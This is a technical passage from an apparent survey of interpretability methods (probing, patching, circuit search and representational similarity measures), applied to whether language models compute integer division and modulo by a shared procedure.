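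A probe that passes all these checks may still be reading a different quantity from the one it targets. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry, so a probe for the answer's last digit could succeed by finding the 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B, using two-digit additions and multiplications that the models answered correctly. They probed for 108 quantities at five layers of each model. Without preprocessing the hidden states, they could decode the quantity in 89% of the combinations of quantity, model and layer.

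For 46 of the quantities, the researchers had listed in advance which related quantities might explain the target's geometric pattern, such as a helix. They removed the directions of those related quantities from the hidden states and checked whether the pattern then stood out more or less clearly against a smooth trend. In 81% of 1,330 tests it did not stand out more, and they count these patterns as inherited from a related quantity. This rule is strict, since a quantity that another one fully determines will nearly always count as inherited. Removing the pattern's directions clearly affected the score of the right answer about as often when the quantity had its own pattern (41% of cases) as when it had inherited one (42%). Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test. Studies of division should therefore remove the directions for the dividend and divisor before attributing a probe's success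 to the quotient.

### The digit-extraction experiment

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task that combines integer division with modulo. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and must give the digit at position D when N is written in base B, counting from 0 on the right:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

The brackets mean rounding down. In base 9 the number 47 is written 52, because 47 = 5 × 9 + 2. With N = 47 and B = 9, the digit at position 0 is 47 mod 9 = 2 and the digit at position 1 is 47 // 9 = 5. Larger numbers can require both operations for the same digit. The number 700 is 857 in base 9, and the formula gives the middle digit in four steps: 9¹ = 9, then 700 / 9 ≈ 77.8, which rounds down to 77, and 77 mod 9 = 5.

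To find out whether a network trained on this task follows those stages, Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from scratch, identical except for their random seeds, with N from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. For testing, they held out every pairing of 100 values of N with five values of B, though the networks saw each of these values in other pairings during training. The networks answered 99.50%, 100% and 100% of the test problems correctly.

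Linear probes then found every quantity in the formula. The table gives the best R² for each one, the R² of a regression on the raw values of N, B and D, and a comparison with untrained copies of the networks. The last column gives the share of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect 1 that training closed, at the layer where that share was largest.

| Quantity | Best R² | Where | R² from raw inputs | Gap closed by training |
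|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | token for D, layer 0 | 0.25 | 98% |
| N / B^D | 0.96 | token for D, layer 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 0.96 | token for D, layer 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Answer | 0.94 | first answer digit, layer 9 | 0.33 | 89% |

This looks like the staged procedure, with the power first, then the quotient, and the answer last. The probes for all four quantities are much more accurate than the regression on raw inputs. The quotient probe's advantage over the untrained networks is much smaller, because most of the quotient's decodability was present before training. The answer was also somewhat easier to decode because the model had already written the first of its two digits by that point.

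The probes were also tested mostly on numbers from their training data, because Darade and Thorat divided individual examples at random between probe training and probe testing. For each test problem, the training data usually included the same N with another base or position. Each network's probes also covered at most 100 combinations of B and D. An R² of 1.00 for B^D therefore doesn't show that the probe would work for a new base.

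The output tokens, where the model produces its two answer digits, receive information from the token for D through attention. To test whether the model uses the quotient that probes can decode from that token, Darade and Thorat blocked this route at some layers and left everything else running. Accuracy was still 99.75% with the route blocked at layers 4 to 9, and 91.04% with it blocked at layers 2 to 9. Blocking it at layer 1 as well cut accuracy to 35.06%, close to the 32.06% that remained when they blocked it at every layer. Most of the information the model uses from the token for D can therefore reach the output tokens by layer 1, although the quotient is easiest to decode at layer 2. This is only suggestive, because probes could already decode the quotient fairly well at earlier layers, and blocking a route can put a network into a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

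Patching gave clearer evidence. In attention, each token has a key, which determines how much other tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Darade and Thorat took the keys and values of the token for D from a second run, the donor, and substituted them wherever the output tokens attend to that token. Suppose the original problem is to find the middle digit of 700 in base 9, which is 5, and the donor problem is to find the middle digit of 300. The donor's quotient is 33, and 33 mod 9 = 6. The answer should change to 6 if the output tokens receive the quotient by this route, but stay the same if they receive only the position, which is 1 in both problems. If the donor problem is instead to find the digit at position 0 of 700, the answer should change to 7.

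The results fitted the second account almost perfectly. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the networks gave the original answer every time. When it differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time and never the original one. Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases on average (43% to 81% across the three networks), so D also reaches the output through other layers. A smaller, five-layer network behaved the same way.

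Some token other than D might have computed the quotient and passed it on, so Darade and Thorat searched for a sparse circuit. Working backwards from the output tokens, they kept the attention routes whose removal lowered accuracy and blocked the rest. The circuits kept about 28% of the possible connections between tokens and still answered 93.40% of test problems correctly. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three networks' circuits, 17 appeared in all three. In these circuits, N, B and D travel to the output tokens by mostly separate routes and combine only there. Searches with other thresholds found no stable connection that combined them earlier. The method finds one set of routes that is enough for most problems, but the networks may also use others.

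The experiment refutes the version of the staged procedure in which the token for D passes a quotient to the output tokens. The networks may well divide and then take a remainder at the output tokens, once N, B and D are available there, but Darade and Thorat did not analyse that computation. We therefore cannot tell whether the networks use one procedure to answer 47 // 9 and 47 mod 9, even though the two questions differ only in D.

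The quotient at the token for D may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token, so calculations that are useful at the output can also run at tokens where their results aren't used. If so, a researcher comparing hidden states at that token could find a quotient on both kinds of question and mistake it for a shared step, even though it never reaches the output.

Other models show similar gaps between what probes find and what affects the output. Hierarchical reasoning models are recurrent networks with two internal states. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes found the path through a maze in both states, but patching one state transferred the path more strongly than patching the other. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3 14B could often recover the broader concept a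 word belongs to, but the directions they used only weakly affected the model's predictions.

### Carries that could be decoded but not changed

The networks in the digit-extraction experiment were small and had learned a single task. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for a similar gap in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using additions of two to six digits. Dalton compared an early version of the model with the final one. Both wrote out their reasoning, but the final version had been trained further, including with reinforcement learning.

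The intermediate quantity was the carry. In 27 + 15, we carry 1 from the units column to the tens column, and the answer is 42. If we could change that carry to 0 inside the model without changing anything else, the model's answer should become 32.

Probes at the end of the prompt predicted the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. They were much less accurate than the nearly perfect carry probes that Yan fitted to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, perhaps partly because Dalton had at most 192 training problems.

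To steer the model, Dalton took the direction u that a carry probe uses and moved the hidden state along it until its position matched the average for the opposite carry:

h′ = h + (μ − u · h) u,

where μ is that average position. The test covered two layers, three token positions and 73 problems in which changing the carry should alter exactly one digit. For comparison, Dalton moved the state by the same distance in random directions at right angles to u. The carry direction did no better than these. Its extra effect on the log probability of the predicted answer was 0.004 in the early version and −0.002 in the final one, and neither differed reliably from zero.

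A probe's direction can be a poor choice for steering even when the model uses the quantity. For example, a hidden state might have two entries, the first equal to the carry plus some noise and the second equal to the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction involves both entries equally. Changing the carry changes only the first entry, but steering along the probe's direction would also change the second. Real probes have this problem to a considerable degree. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared each probe's weights with the direction in which the hidden states of its two classes varied, and the median cosine similarity was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

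Dalton therefore also tried two methods that do not rely on a probe's direction. The first, distributed alignment search, learns which part of the hidden state to swap from how the swaps affect the answer. It produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs in the early version and 12.5% in the final one, although the swapped part covered about half of the hidden state. The second method, patching whole hidden states at eight consecutive tokens, never produced the full predicted answer, but it made the predicted digit more likely than the original in 42% of cases.

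These failures do not show that the carry is irrelevant. Dalton notes that it may be spread over more tokens or layers, that the model may store it non-linearly, or that the interventions were in the wrong place. The model may also undo a change to a few hidden states by looking up the carry in its written reasoning. When Dalton blocked attention to the sentence that applied a carry, the models' answers suffered little more than when a random sentence was hidden. Also hiding the preceding sentence, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final version clearly more than hiding two random sentences. By contrast, interventions on Fourier features, which can also be decoded, have changed the answers of Llama-3.1-8B in the way expected from the features' structure.

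### Comparing several algorithms in one model

A more informative design tests several candidate algorithms at once, on a task where some of them should be enough only some of the time. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with a few hidden states. At each step the process emits a symbol that depends on its current state, then moves to a new state at random. The language model is given only the symbols and has to predict the next one.

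The best possible predictor tracks how likely each hidden state is, given all the symbols so far. Methods that need less computation can predict almost as well. A bigram predictor uses only the latest symbol. A "soft n-gram" predictor combines the last few symbols with weights that it learns from the sequence itself. Spectral methods estimate the hidden process from how often pairs and triples of symbols occur.

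Dai and colleagues compared two settings. In the first, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are unreliable, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many of them. In the second, the latest symbol nearly identifies the hidden state, and a bigram predictor does almost as well as any other.

For each candidate algorithm, the researchers computed its internal state at every point in a sequence and trained probes to predict that state from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B. They first reduced each hidden state to its main directions of variation, eight in the key comparison, so that a probe could not rely on minor ones. Then they patched the model with information from a second sequence and checked whether its prediction moved towards the one the algorithm would make for that sequence. The patches included replacing the whole hidden state, replacing only the part along those eight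 directions, and making the smallest change that would make the probe output the second sequence's value.

Probes decoded the bigram predictor's state well in both settings. Patching that state steered the model in the second setting, where bigrams suffice, but had essentially no effect in the first. Patching the soft n-gram state had the strongest effect across the two settings. In the first setting, the model's predictions also matched those of a simple version of the soft n-gram method after 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral predictors had not caught up after 4,096. The behavioural and patching evidence therefore agree, which neither the digit-extraction study nor the carry study could show.

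In the first setting, probes could decode the best predictor's state from the first three layers of Qwen3-1.7B, but even replacing the whole hidden state there did not steer the model. OLMo-2-1B was poor at the task, and no patch worked on it, although the state was highly decodable throughout.

For the soft n-gram method, the internal state that Dai and colleagues used is the method's set of scores for the next symbol, which is nearly its output. A successful patch is therefore good evidence that the model makes predictions like the method's, but weaker evidence that it reaches them by the same steps.

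The bigram result is the most useful for division because the model contained the same quantity in both settings but used it in only one. Similarly, a probe might find the quotient equally well on 47 // 9 and 47 mod 9 even if only the first answer depends on it, so researchers have to test the quotient's effect on each kind of prompt separately.

### Probes applied to another task

If a model stores a quantity the same way for two tasks, a probe trained on one should work on the other. Sun and colleagues tested this with error detectors, probes that predict whether the first digit of the model's answer will be right. They trained the detectors on plain three-digit sums, then applied them to addition-only word problems adapted from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Gemma 2 2B wrote each step of its solution as an equation, and the detectors took its hidden state at each equals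 sign as input. They were about 85% accurate, nearly as good as detectors trained on the word problems themselves. When the model wrote its reasoning in ordinary prose, the best detector, trained on sums of three to five digits, reached 72%, where guessing would give 50%.

The two tasks share a calculation, since each step of the word problems is a sum. But probes also transfer between different operations. In recognising three-digit numbers, a probe that Yan trained on addition was nearly 90% accurate on both subtraction and multiplication. Multiplying two numbers takes different steps from adding them, so a common way of storing numbers better explains this transfer.

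Suppose we train a probe to predict the quotient from hidden states on integer-division prompts, and it then finds 5 in the hidden state for 47 mod 9. The model may have computed the quotient as a step towards the remainder. The probe may instead derive 5 from 47 and 9, if the model stores these numbers along the same directions in both tasks. Or the model may compute the quotient in both tasks but not use it to find the remainder. In all three cases the tasks share a code, meaning that the same directions of the hidden state carry the same information in both, but they share a procedure only in the first.

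A probe's failure to transfer also does not show that the procedures differ. The model could follow the same steps but store the quotient along different directions on modulo prompts, and the old probe would then miss it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas ran the largest of these transfer tests, on 25 tasks that included arithmetic, logic puzzles, tracking objects and judging sarcasm. Their probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would correct a wrong direct answer. They scored above chance on 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The average AUROC was 0.71 in Llama and 0.67 in Qwen between tasks of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 between tasks of different types. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred less well in Llama, averaging only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types. Position in the chain did not explain the transfer, since probes trained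 on the shuffled labels scored 0.52 and 0.51 on other tasks.

They then tested whether the shared pattern could control the answers. For each question, they built a direction from the states in its own chain that had and had not produced the right answer, then turned the direct prompt's hidden state towards it. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. Choosing these states required knowing the correct answer, so the result shows that a helpful direction exists for most questions, but not how the model could find it. When they instead used the average direction for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions used to compute that average. The features that let one probe work across many questions were therefore not enough to make the model answer those questions correctly.

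A probe that transfers to a new task is also weak evidence that the model will succeed on that task. Gemma 2 2B answers 98.6% of plain three-digit sums correctly but solved only 29.6% of the addition word problems, even though the error detectors still worked on them. It got 94.1% of the correctly formatted steps right, but it wrote 17% of the steps in the wrong format, and a problem with several steps fails if any step does. Locating the errors did not help much either. When Sun and colleagues prompted the model to redo 178 wrong steps that the detectors had flagged, it corrected at most 21. Llama-3.2-1B's failures on longer numbers showed that making a quantity easier to decode does not by itself fix a model's errors.

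## Measuring how similar two tasks' hidden states are

To train a probe, researchers must choose a quantity for it to predict, and they may choose one that the model never computes. Similarity scores avoid this problem because they compare hidden states as a whole, but as a result, anything two tasks have in common can raise the score, including the numbers in the question.

### Six measures

Suppose we give a model n pairs of questions, such as 47 // 9 and 47 mod 9, and record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, using the same layer throughout. We put the integer-division states in the rows of a matrix X and the modulo states in the rows of Y, so that row i of both matrices comes from pair i. For most measures, researchers then centre the matrices by subtracting each column's average.

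Cosine similarity compares two states x and y directly:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|).

Without centring, a component shared by all states can dominate the result. If every state is the sum of one fixed vector of length 2 and an individual vector of length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other, then any two states have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subtracting the fixed vector reduces it to 0.

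Subspace overlap measures whether the states for two tasks vary along the same directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions v₁, …, v_k along which the states for one task, here X, vary most. The overlap is the share of the other task's variance that lies along them:

overlap = (Var(Yv₁) + … + Var(Yv_k)) / Var(Y).

The other four measures compare how the problems are arranged relative to each other. RSA lists the distance between every two states in X, makes the same list for Y, and correlates the two lists. The score is high if problems that lie close together in one task also lie close together in the other. Linear CKA does much the same with dot products in place of distances. For centred matrices, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it as

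CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after we rotate, shift and resize one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible:

M² = min ‖sXR + 1tᵀ − Y‖².

Here R is a rotation or reflection, s a change of size, and t a shift that applies to every row.

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first reduces each set of states to its main directions, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). It then finds the weighted sum of X's directions and the weighted sum of Y's directions that correlate most strongly, then a second such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations.

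The measures can give very different scores for the same hidden states. Suppose a model's hidden states have two entries, and the states for three numbers lie at −1, 0 and 1 on the first axis in task A and on the second axis in task B. The rows of X are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the rows of Y are (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The matrices XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX each have a single nonzero entry, which is 2, so CKA is 2² / (2 × 2) = 1, the highest possible score. But the two states for the first number are at right angles, since (−1)(0) + (0)(−1) = 0, and so are the two states for the third. The middle number's states are both zero, so they have no direction to compare. The subspace overlap is also 0, because the states for task B do not vary along the first axis.

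| Measure | What it ignores | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | lengths of the vectors | 0 |
| Subspace overlap | where each problem lies along the directions | 0 |
| RSA | rotation, shift, overall size | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, shift, overall size | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | rotation, shift, overall size | 0 (a perfect fit) |
| SVCCA | all of these, and unequal stretching of the directions it keeps | 1 |

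A component that reads only the first axis could tell the three numbers apart in task A but not in task B, even though the CKA is 1. However, a suitable rotation can restore causal control between the tasks.

Conversely, subspace overlap can be misleadingly high when two tasks arrange the numbers differently. If both tasks use the first axis but task B puts the three numbers at 0, 1 and −1, the overlap is 1 and CKA is only 0.25.

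SVCCA and CKA differ when one direction is stretched. Suppose four problems lie at the corners of a square in one task, and the square is three times as long in one direction in the other task. SVCCA is still 1, while CKA falls to 0.78. It is debatable whether a measure should ignore such stretching. A later layer could undo it by using smaller weights, so it need not affect what the model can compute. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that if hidden states have at least as many entries as there are examples, any measure that ignores all reversible linear changes gives every pair of representations the same score (provided that no example's state is a combination of the others'). Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so a study of a few hundred prompts would have this problem. SVCCA avoids it only by discarding some directions.

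### What else the two questions share

A high similarity score between integer division and modulo could come from the prompts alone. "47 // 9 =" and "47 mod 9 =" have the same layout and end with the same token, which adds a constant part to both tasks' hidden states. Cosine similarity includes this part unless researchers centre the states first. CKA removes it by centring each task's states separately, but this can also remove a real difference between the tasks, such as a fixed vector that the model might add to every modulo state to mark the operation.

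The operands are a larger problem. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how much shared inputs can raise similarity scores between image-recognition networks called ResNets. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, then compared their first layers on 20 images. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images, even though those two should have much more in common. Images that look alike produce similar states in the first layer of almost any network, so the arrangement of the states partly reflects the images.

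Usama and Chang found the same effect in language models. On 800 reasoning problems, 14 models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 after training. Both studies compared different networks on the same inputs. I expect shared operands to matter at least as much when we compare two tasks within one network, because both prompts also pass through the same weights.

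Number size can dominate a score even when it is only one of many things in the hidden state. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small attention model to read a sequence of numbers and report the largest so far. A single direction, which tracked size, held 70% of the variance in its number vectors. Suppose the states for integer division and modulo both contain such a direction, and that the other 30% of the variance is spread evenly over ten directions whose contents are unrelated in the two tasks. CKA gives each direction a weight equal to its variance squared, so the score is

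0.7² / (0.7² + 10 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.98.

The two tasks would look almost identical even though they shared only the size of the numbers. The number of digits can have a similar effect, since *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the states for numbers are warped where the digit count changes, such as between 99 and 100.

In late layers, the answer tokens become important to how similar two tasks' hidden states are. A model about to write 5 must have a state that gives the token "5" a high score, and it computes this score with the same weights whichever operation produced the 5. Even when the answers differ, the model is about to write a number in both tasks.

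Similar difficulty may also make states alike, though the evidence is mixed. Usama and Chang sorted their problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. Average CKA between models was 0.897 on the hardest problems and 0.830 on the easiest. They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a prompt they cannot solve, and that this makes their states more alike. On school mathematics problems the pattern reversed, with an average CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Difficulty could therefore raise or lower the score when a researcher compares two arithmetic tasks. Matching the tasks for difficulty, or using only problems that the model solves in both, would help control for this.

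### How the choice of pairs affects the score

All of these measures except subspace overlap depend on how we pair integer-division prompts with modulo prompts. The obvious choice is to pair prompts with the same operands, as we did with 47 // 9 and 47 mod 9, so that both states can contain 47 and 9. But the answers then usually differ, so a low score in a late layer may only mean that the model is about to write 5 for one prompt and 2 for the other.

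Researchers could instead pair prompts with the same answer, such as 47 // 9 and 50 mod 9, which both equal 5. A high score in the late layers would then be unsurprising.

Prompts paired by quotient may have similar hidden states even if the model never computes the quotient, because their operands are in a similar ratio. An example of such a pair is 47 // 9 and 38 mod 7, which has a quotient of 5 and a remainder of 3. If the divisor is always 9, a quotient of 5 requires a dividend from 45 to 53, and a model may have similar states for 47 and 50 without dividing.

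Averaging makes this worse. Suppose a researcher averages the hidden states for each quotient from 1 to 9, separately for each task. For a fixed divisor, the dividends grow with the quotient in both tasks, so the averages for each task would probably follow a number line, and CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance would all show a close match.

### A better-controlled comparison

The most useful control is a third operation on the same operands in the same template, such as 47 + 9. If CKA is 0.90 between modulo and integer division and 0.89 between modulo and addition, the relation between quotients and remainders adds almost nothing to the similarity. In the *Modular Arithmetic* study, even random pairs of sums had similar activations, so we might expect high baselines. Testing several control operations would be best, because some may share steps with modulo. Subtraction, for example, is part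 of both the quotient-first procedure and repeated subtraction.

Linear CKA can be very high by chance when there are few prompts. If X and Y contain only independent random numbers, with n rows and p columns each, the score is roughly p / (p + n), or about 0.95 for 200 prompts and 4,096 entries. The bias is usually smaller for real hidden states because they vary mainly along a few directions. Researchers can measure it by shuffling the rows of Y and computing the score again.

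A complete shuffle is still an easy baseline to beat, because it separates problems with the same operands. A stricter version swaps partners only among prompts with the same divisor and dividends of similar size. If the correct pairs still score clearly higher, the divisor and the dividend's approximate size cannot explain the difference, though the dividend's exact value could.

A study can also match the operands and the answer at once, because the quotient and remainder are equal whenever a = q(b + 1) and q is less than b. With a divisor of 9, this holds for 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. For example, 50 // 9 and 50 mod 9 are both 5. On these problems, a difference between the two states cannot come from the operands or the answer. Each divisor gives few such problems, so a study would need many divisors.

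Finally, researchers can try to remove the operands from the states. Cui and colleagues compute a matrix K⁰ of similarities between the inputs themselves, and subtract as much of it as a regression can explain from each network's matrix of similarities K:

K′ = K − αK⁰.

They then compute CKA from the corrected matrices. In their ResNet example, the correction lowered the score for the two random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and the score for the two trained networks from 0.95 to 0.72, so the related pair now scored higher. The correction worked mainly in early layers. In a larger test, they checked how many of 50 pairs of related networks scored clearly above pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all the related pairs did with corrected CKA, while none or 28% did with ordinary CKA, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, almost none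 did with either version.

Division is harder to correct for because the operands determine both the quotient and the remainder, so removing everything that can be computed from 47 and 9 also removes both answers. A more careful method subtracts from each entry of the hidden state the best-fitting sum of two terms, one that depends only on the dividend and one that depends only on the divisor. Whatever is left must depend on the two numbers in combination, as an exact quotient does. This can still remove too much, because the logarithm of a / b is log a − log b, which is such a sum. If a model stored the approximate quotient on a logarithmic scale, the subtraction would remove it. The two tasks may therefore share a quotient even if the score disappears after this correction.

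### Numbers across tasks

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, used several of these measures to compare number representations across tasks. They studied BERT, which reads text in both directions; GPT-2; Qwen2.5; and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics. The tasks included counting, comparing, adding, multiplying, naming the number before or after another, and judging whether a number is odd or prime. For each task they wrote five sentences, such as "The number before four is three", and recorded the hidden state at the target number, here "three". The numbers ran from 1 to 9. Most of the results come from a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

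In Qwen2.5-Math, subspace overlap between tasks was mostly below 0.2. The main exception was naming the next and the previous number, at 0.36 to 0.42. SVCCA was typically 0.80 to 0.90. Across all the models, the average Procrustes distance between tasks was about 0.010, and shuffling which number was which raised it to between 0.077 and 0.273. The researchers conclude that the models keep the same relations between numbers in every task but store them in separate subspaces, so that the tasks interfere less with each other.

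This is the pattern in the three-number example, where two lines had the same shape but lay on perpendicular axes. The Procrustes result is convincing because it comes with a shuffled baseline. Hu and colleagues report no such baseline for SVCCA, although SVCCA needs it more. For two unrelated sets of k random components over n examples, SVCCA gives an average squared correlation of about k / (n − 1). Five sentences for each of nine numbers give 45 states per task. If SVCCA kept 20 components, the average squared correlation would be about 0.45 by chance, which corresponds to typical correlations of about 0.67.

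Whether an overlap of 0.2 is low also depends on what we compare it with. It is small as a share of the variance, but hidden states in Qwen2.5-Math have thousands of entries, so the overlap with 20 random directions would be below 0.01. The 88.8-degree angle between the direction for odd and even numbers and the direction for size is also hard to interpret, because two random directions in such a large space would be nearly perpendicular too.

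The sentences limit what the study can show about calculation. Each one contains its own answer, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at that answer, so the model had already read the number and did not need to compute it. At the last token of "47 mod 9 =", by contrast, a model has no answer to read. The state for "three" also starts from the same vector in every task, so the shared arrangement may simply be that of the nine number tokens. This would fit another of the study's results: numbers also tended to fall in order when Hu and colleagues took them from ordinary Wikipedia sentences or inserted them at random into Wikipedia text, where there was nothing to calculate.

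None of the tasks was division. The closest task to modulo was judging whether a number is odd, which depends on the remainder when it is divided by 2. SVCCA with the other tasks was lower than usual for both this task and judging whether a number is prime.

### Whether similarity is evidence of shared computation

Even with perfect controls, a high similarity score might be weak evidence of how a model reaches its answers. The later layers are the same for both tasks, so if the hidden states for 47 // 9 and 47 mod 9 were identical at every token, the model would give the same answer to both. The correct answers are 5 and 2, so the states must differ somewhere if the model gets both right, but the difference may account for only a small part of the variance.

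*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that a feature a network needs can explain little of the variance in its hidden states. The researchers trained simple networks on 32 binary inputs to give two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard one was the sum of four other inputs mod 2. The networks learned to produce both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Plotted along their two main directions, the states formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. The gap narrowed but did not close when the networks were trained on the hard feature first. A similarity score computed from these states would mostly reflect the copied input and very little of the modular sum, although the networks computed both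 equally well.

Hindupur and colleagues found that two operations can use different parts of the same geometry. Their model had to compare numbers to find the largest, then report which number it was. They replaced only the component along the direction that tracks size with its value for a larger number. This changed which number the model selected in 40% of the cases where it should have, and changed the reported number in under 1%. Replacing everything except that component changed the reported number in 92% of cases and the selection in under 3%. Similarly, a model could represent 47 the same way for integer division and modulo, but use its size for division and its position on a circle for modulo. RSA and CKA would then give a high score even though the procedures were different.

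In their critique *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed how networks' neurons were organised. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and, for half of them, added a training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both kinds reached about 98.5% accuracy. Similarity to the ordinary networks was 0.976 for both kinds by CKA, and by RSA it was 0.961 for the specialised networks and 0.958 for the ordinary ones. By a measure that compares how the neurons are organised, it was 0.502 for the specialised networks and 0.958 for the ordinary ones. The specialised networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%).

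I find this result less damaging than the paper suggests. CKA ignores rotations by design, so we should not expect it to detect how a network divides its work between individual neurons. Specialisation also does not show that the networks follow different steps. But the result does undermine any argument that a high CKA implies a shared circuit, and premise 3 of the inference about division depends on that argument.

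In language models, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* compared RSA with patching on number representations. The pattern RSA detected was clearest in layers 16 to 27, where patching changed the model's confidence by at most 0.06. Patching had more effect in earlier layers, where the pattern was still forming, so a researcher who chose the layer with the highest RSA score would have missed them.

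Networks can also compute the same function with dissimilar states. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that function and hidden representation can vary independently in networks made only of linear layers. In their simulations, how well one network's states predicted another's depended mainly on the kind of solution each had found, and much less on whether they computed the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends part of this to non-linear networks, and finds that the more surplus neurons a network has, the more its states can vary without changing its function.

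This can affect codes for positions on a circle, which matter for remainders. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four neurons spaced evenly around a circle, each of which responds to the half of the circle nearest to it. If the neurons sit at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at any of those angles activates one neuron, so the states for different stimuli are orthogonal. If we turn all the neurons by 45 degrees, each of these stimuli activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring stimuli share one. A linear readout can recover the full position from either code, but the linear CKA between them is only 0.82 on these four stimuli. Subtracting the similarity of the inputs does not remove the discrepancy, because the inputs are the same for both codes. A pure Fourier feature would not have this problem,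 since turning a sine and cosine pair is an ordinary rotation, which CKA ignores.

Similarity scores can still be informative. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, found that Procrustes distance and linear CKA separated trained from untrained vision networks well and agreed with measures of the networks' behaviour more closely than linear prediction did. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, describes a theory that links four geometric properties of neural activity to how well knowledge transfers to new tasks, with data from artificial networks, rats and monkeys. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* derives conditions under which representation similarity is informative about whether two networks share an algorithm.

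But a similarity measure can agree with behaviour without showing that two networks share a procedure. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for 24 similarity measures and noted that there is no general ground truth for what the measures should detect. Their six tests check, for example, whether a measure can distinguish networks that differ in accuracy or rely on different shortcuts in the data, but none checks whether two networks carry out the same steps.

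The most ambitious defence of similarity is *Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Nayebi (2026). Its starting point is that hard tasks have few solutions, so networks that solve them with no capacity to spare should end up alike. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish two kinds of alignment. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a shift turns one network's states into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons also match one to one, up to a change of scale. Suppose networks A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Then, under some technical conditions, the share of A's neurons in the first of these layers that have an exact match in B is at least

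m / d,

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number whose non-linear effect the task requires. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task needs 90 of them, at least 90% must match.

The proof relies on the bend in a typical neuron's output, max(0, z), which is flat when z is negative and rises when z is positive. A linear map cannot remove that bend or create a new one, so if B's states match A's both before and after the bend, B must bend in the same place. A second set of theorems shows that, for minimal solutions to hard tasks, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at every earlier layer.

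Usama and Chang suggest that their result reversed for mathematics because arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed must work alike. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. Small networks trained on modular addition give it mixed support. The clock and pizza networks had nearly the same geometry, but most of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained used no circles.

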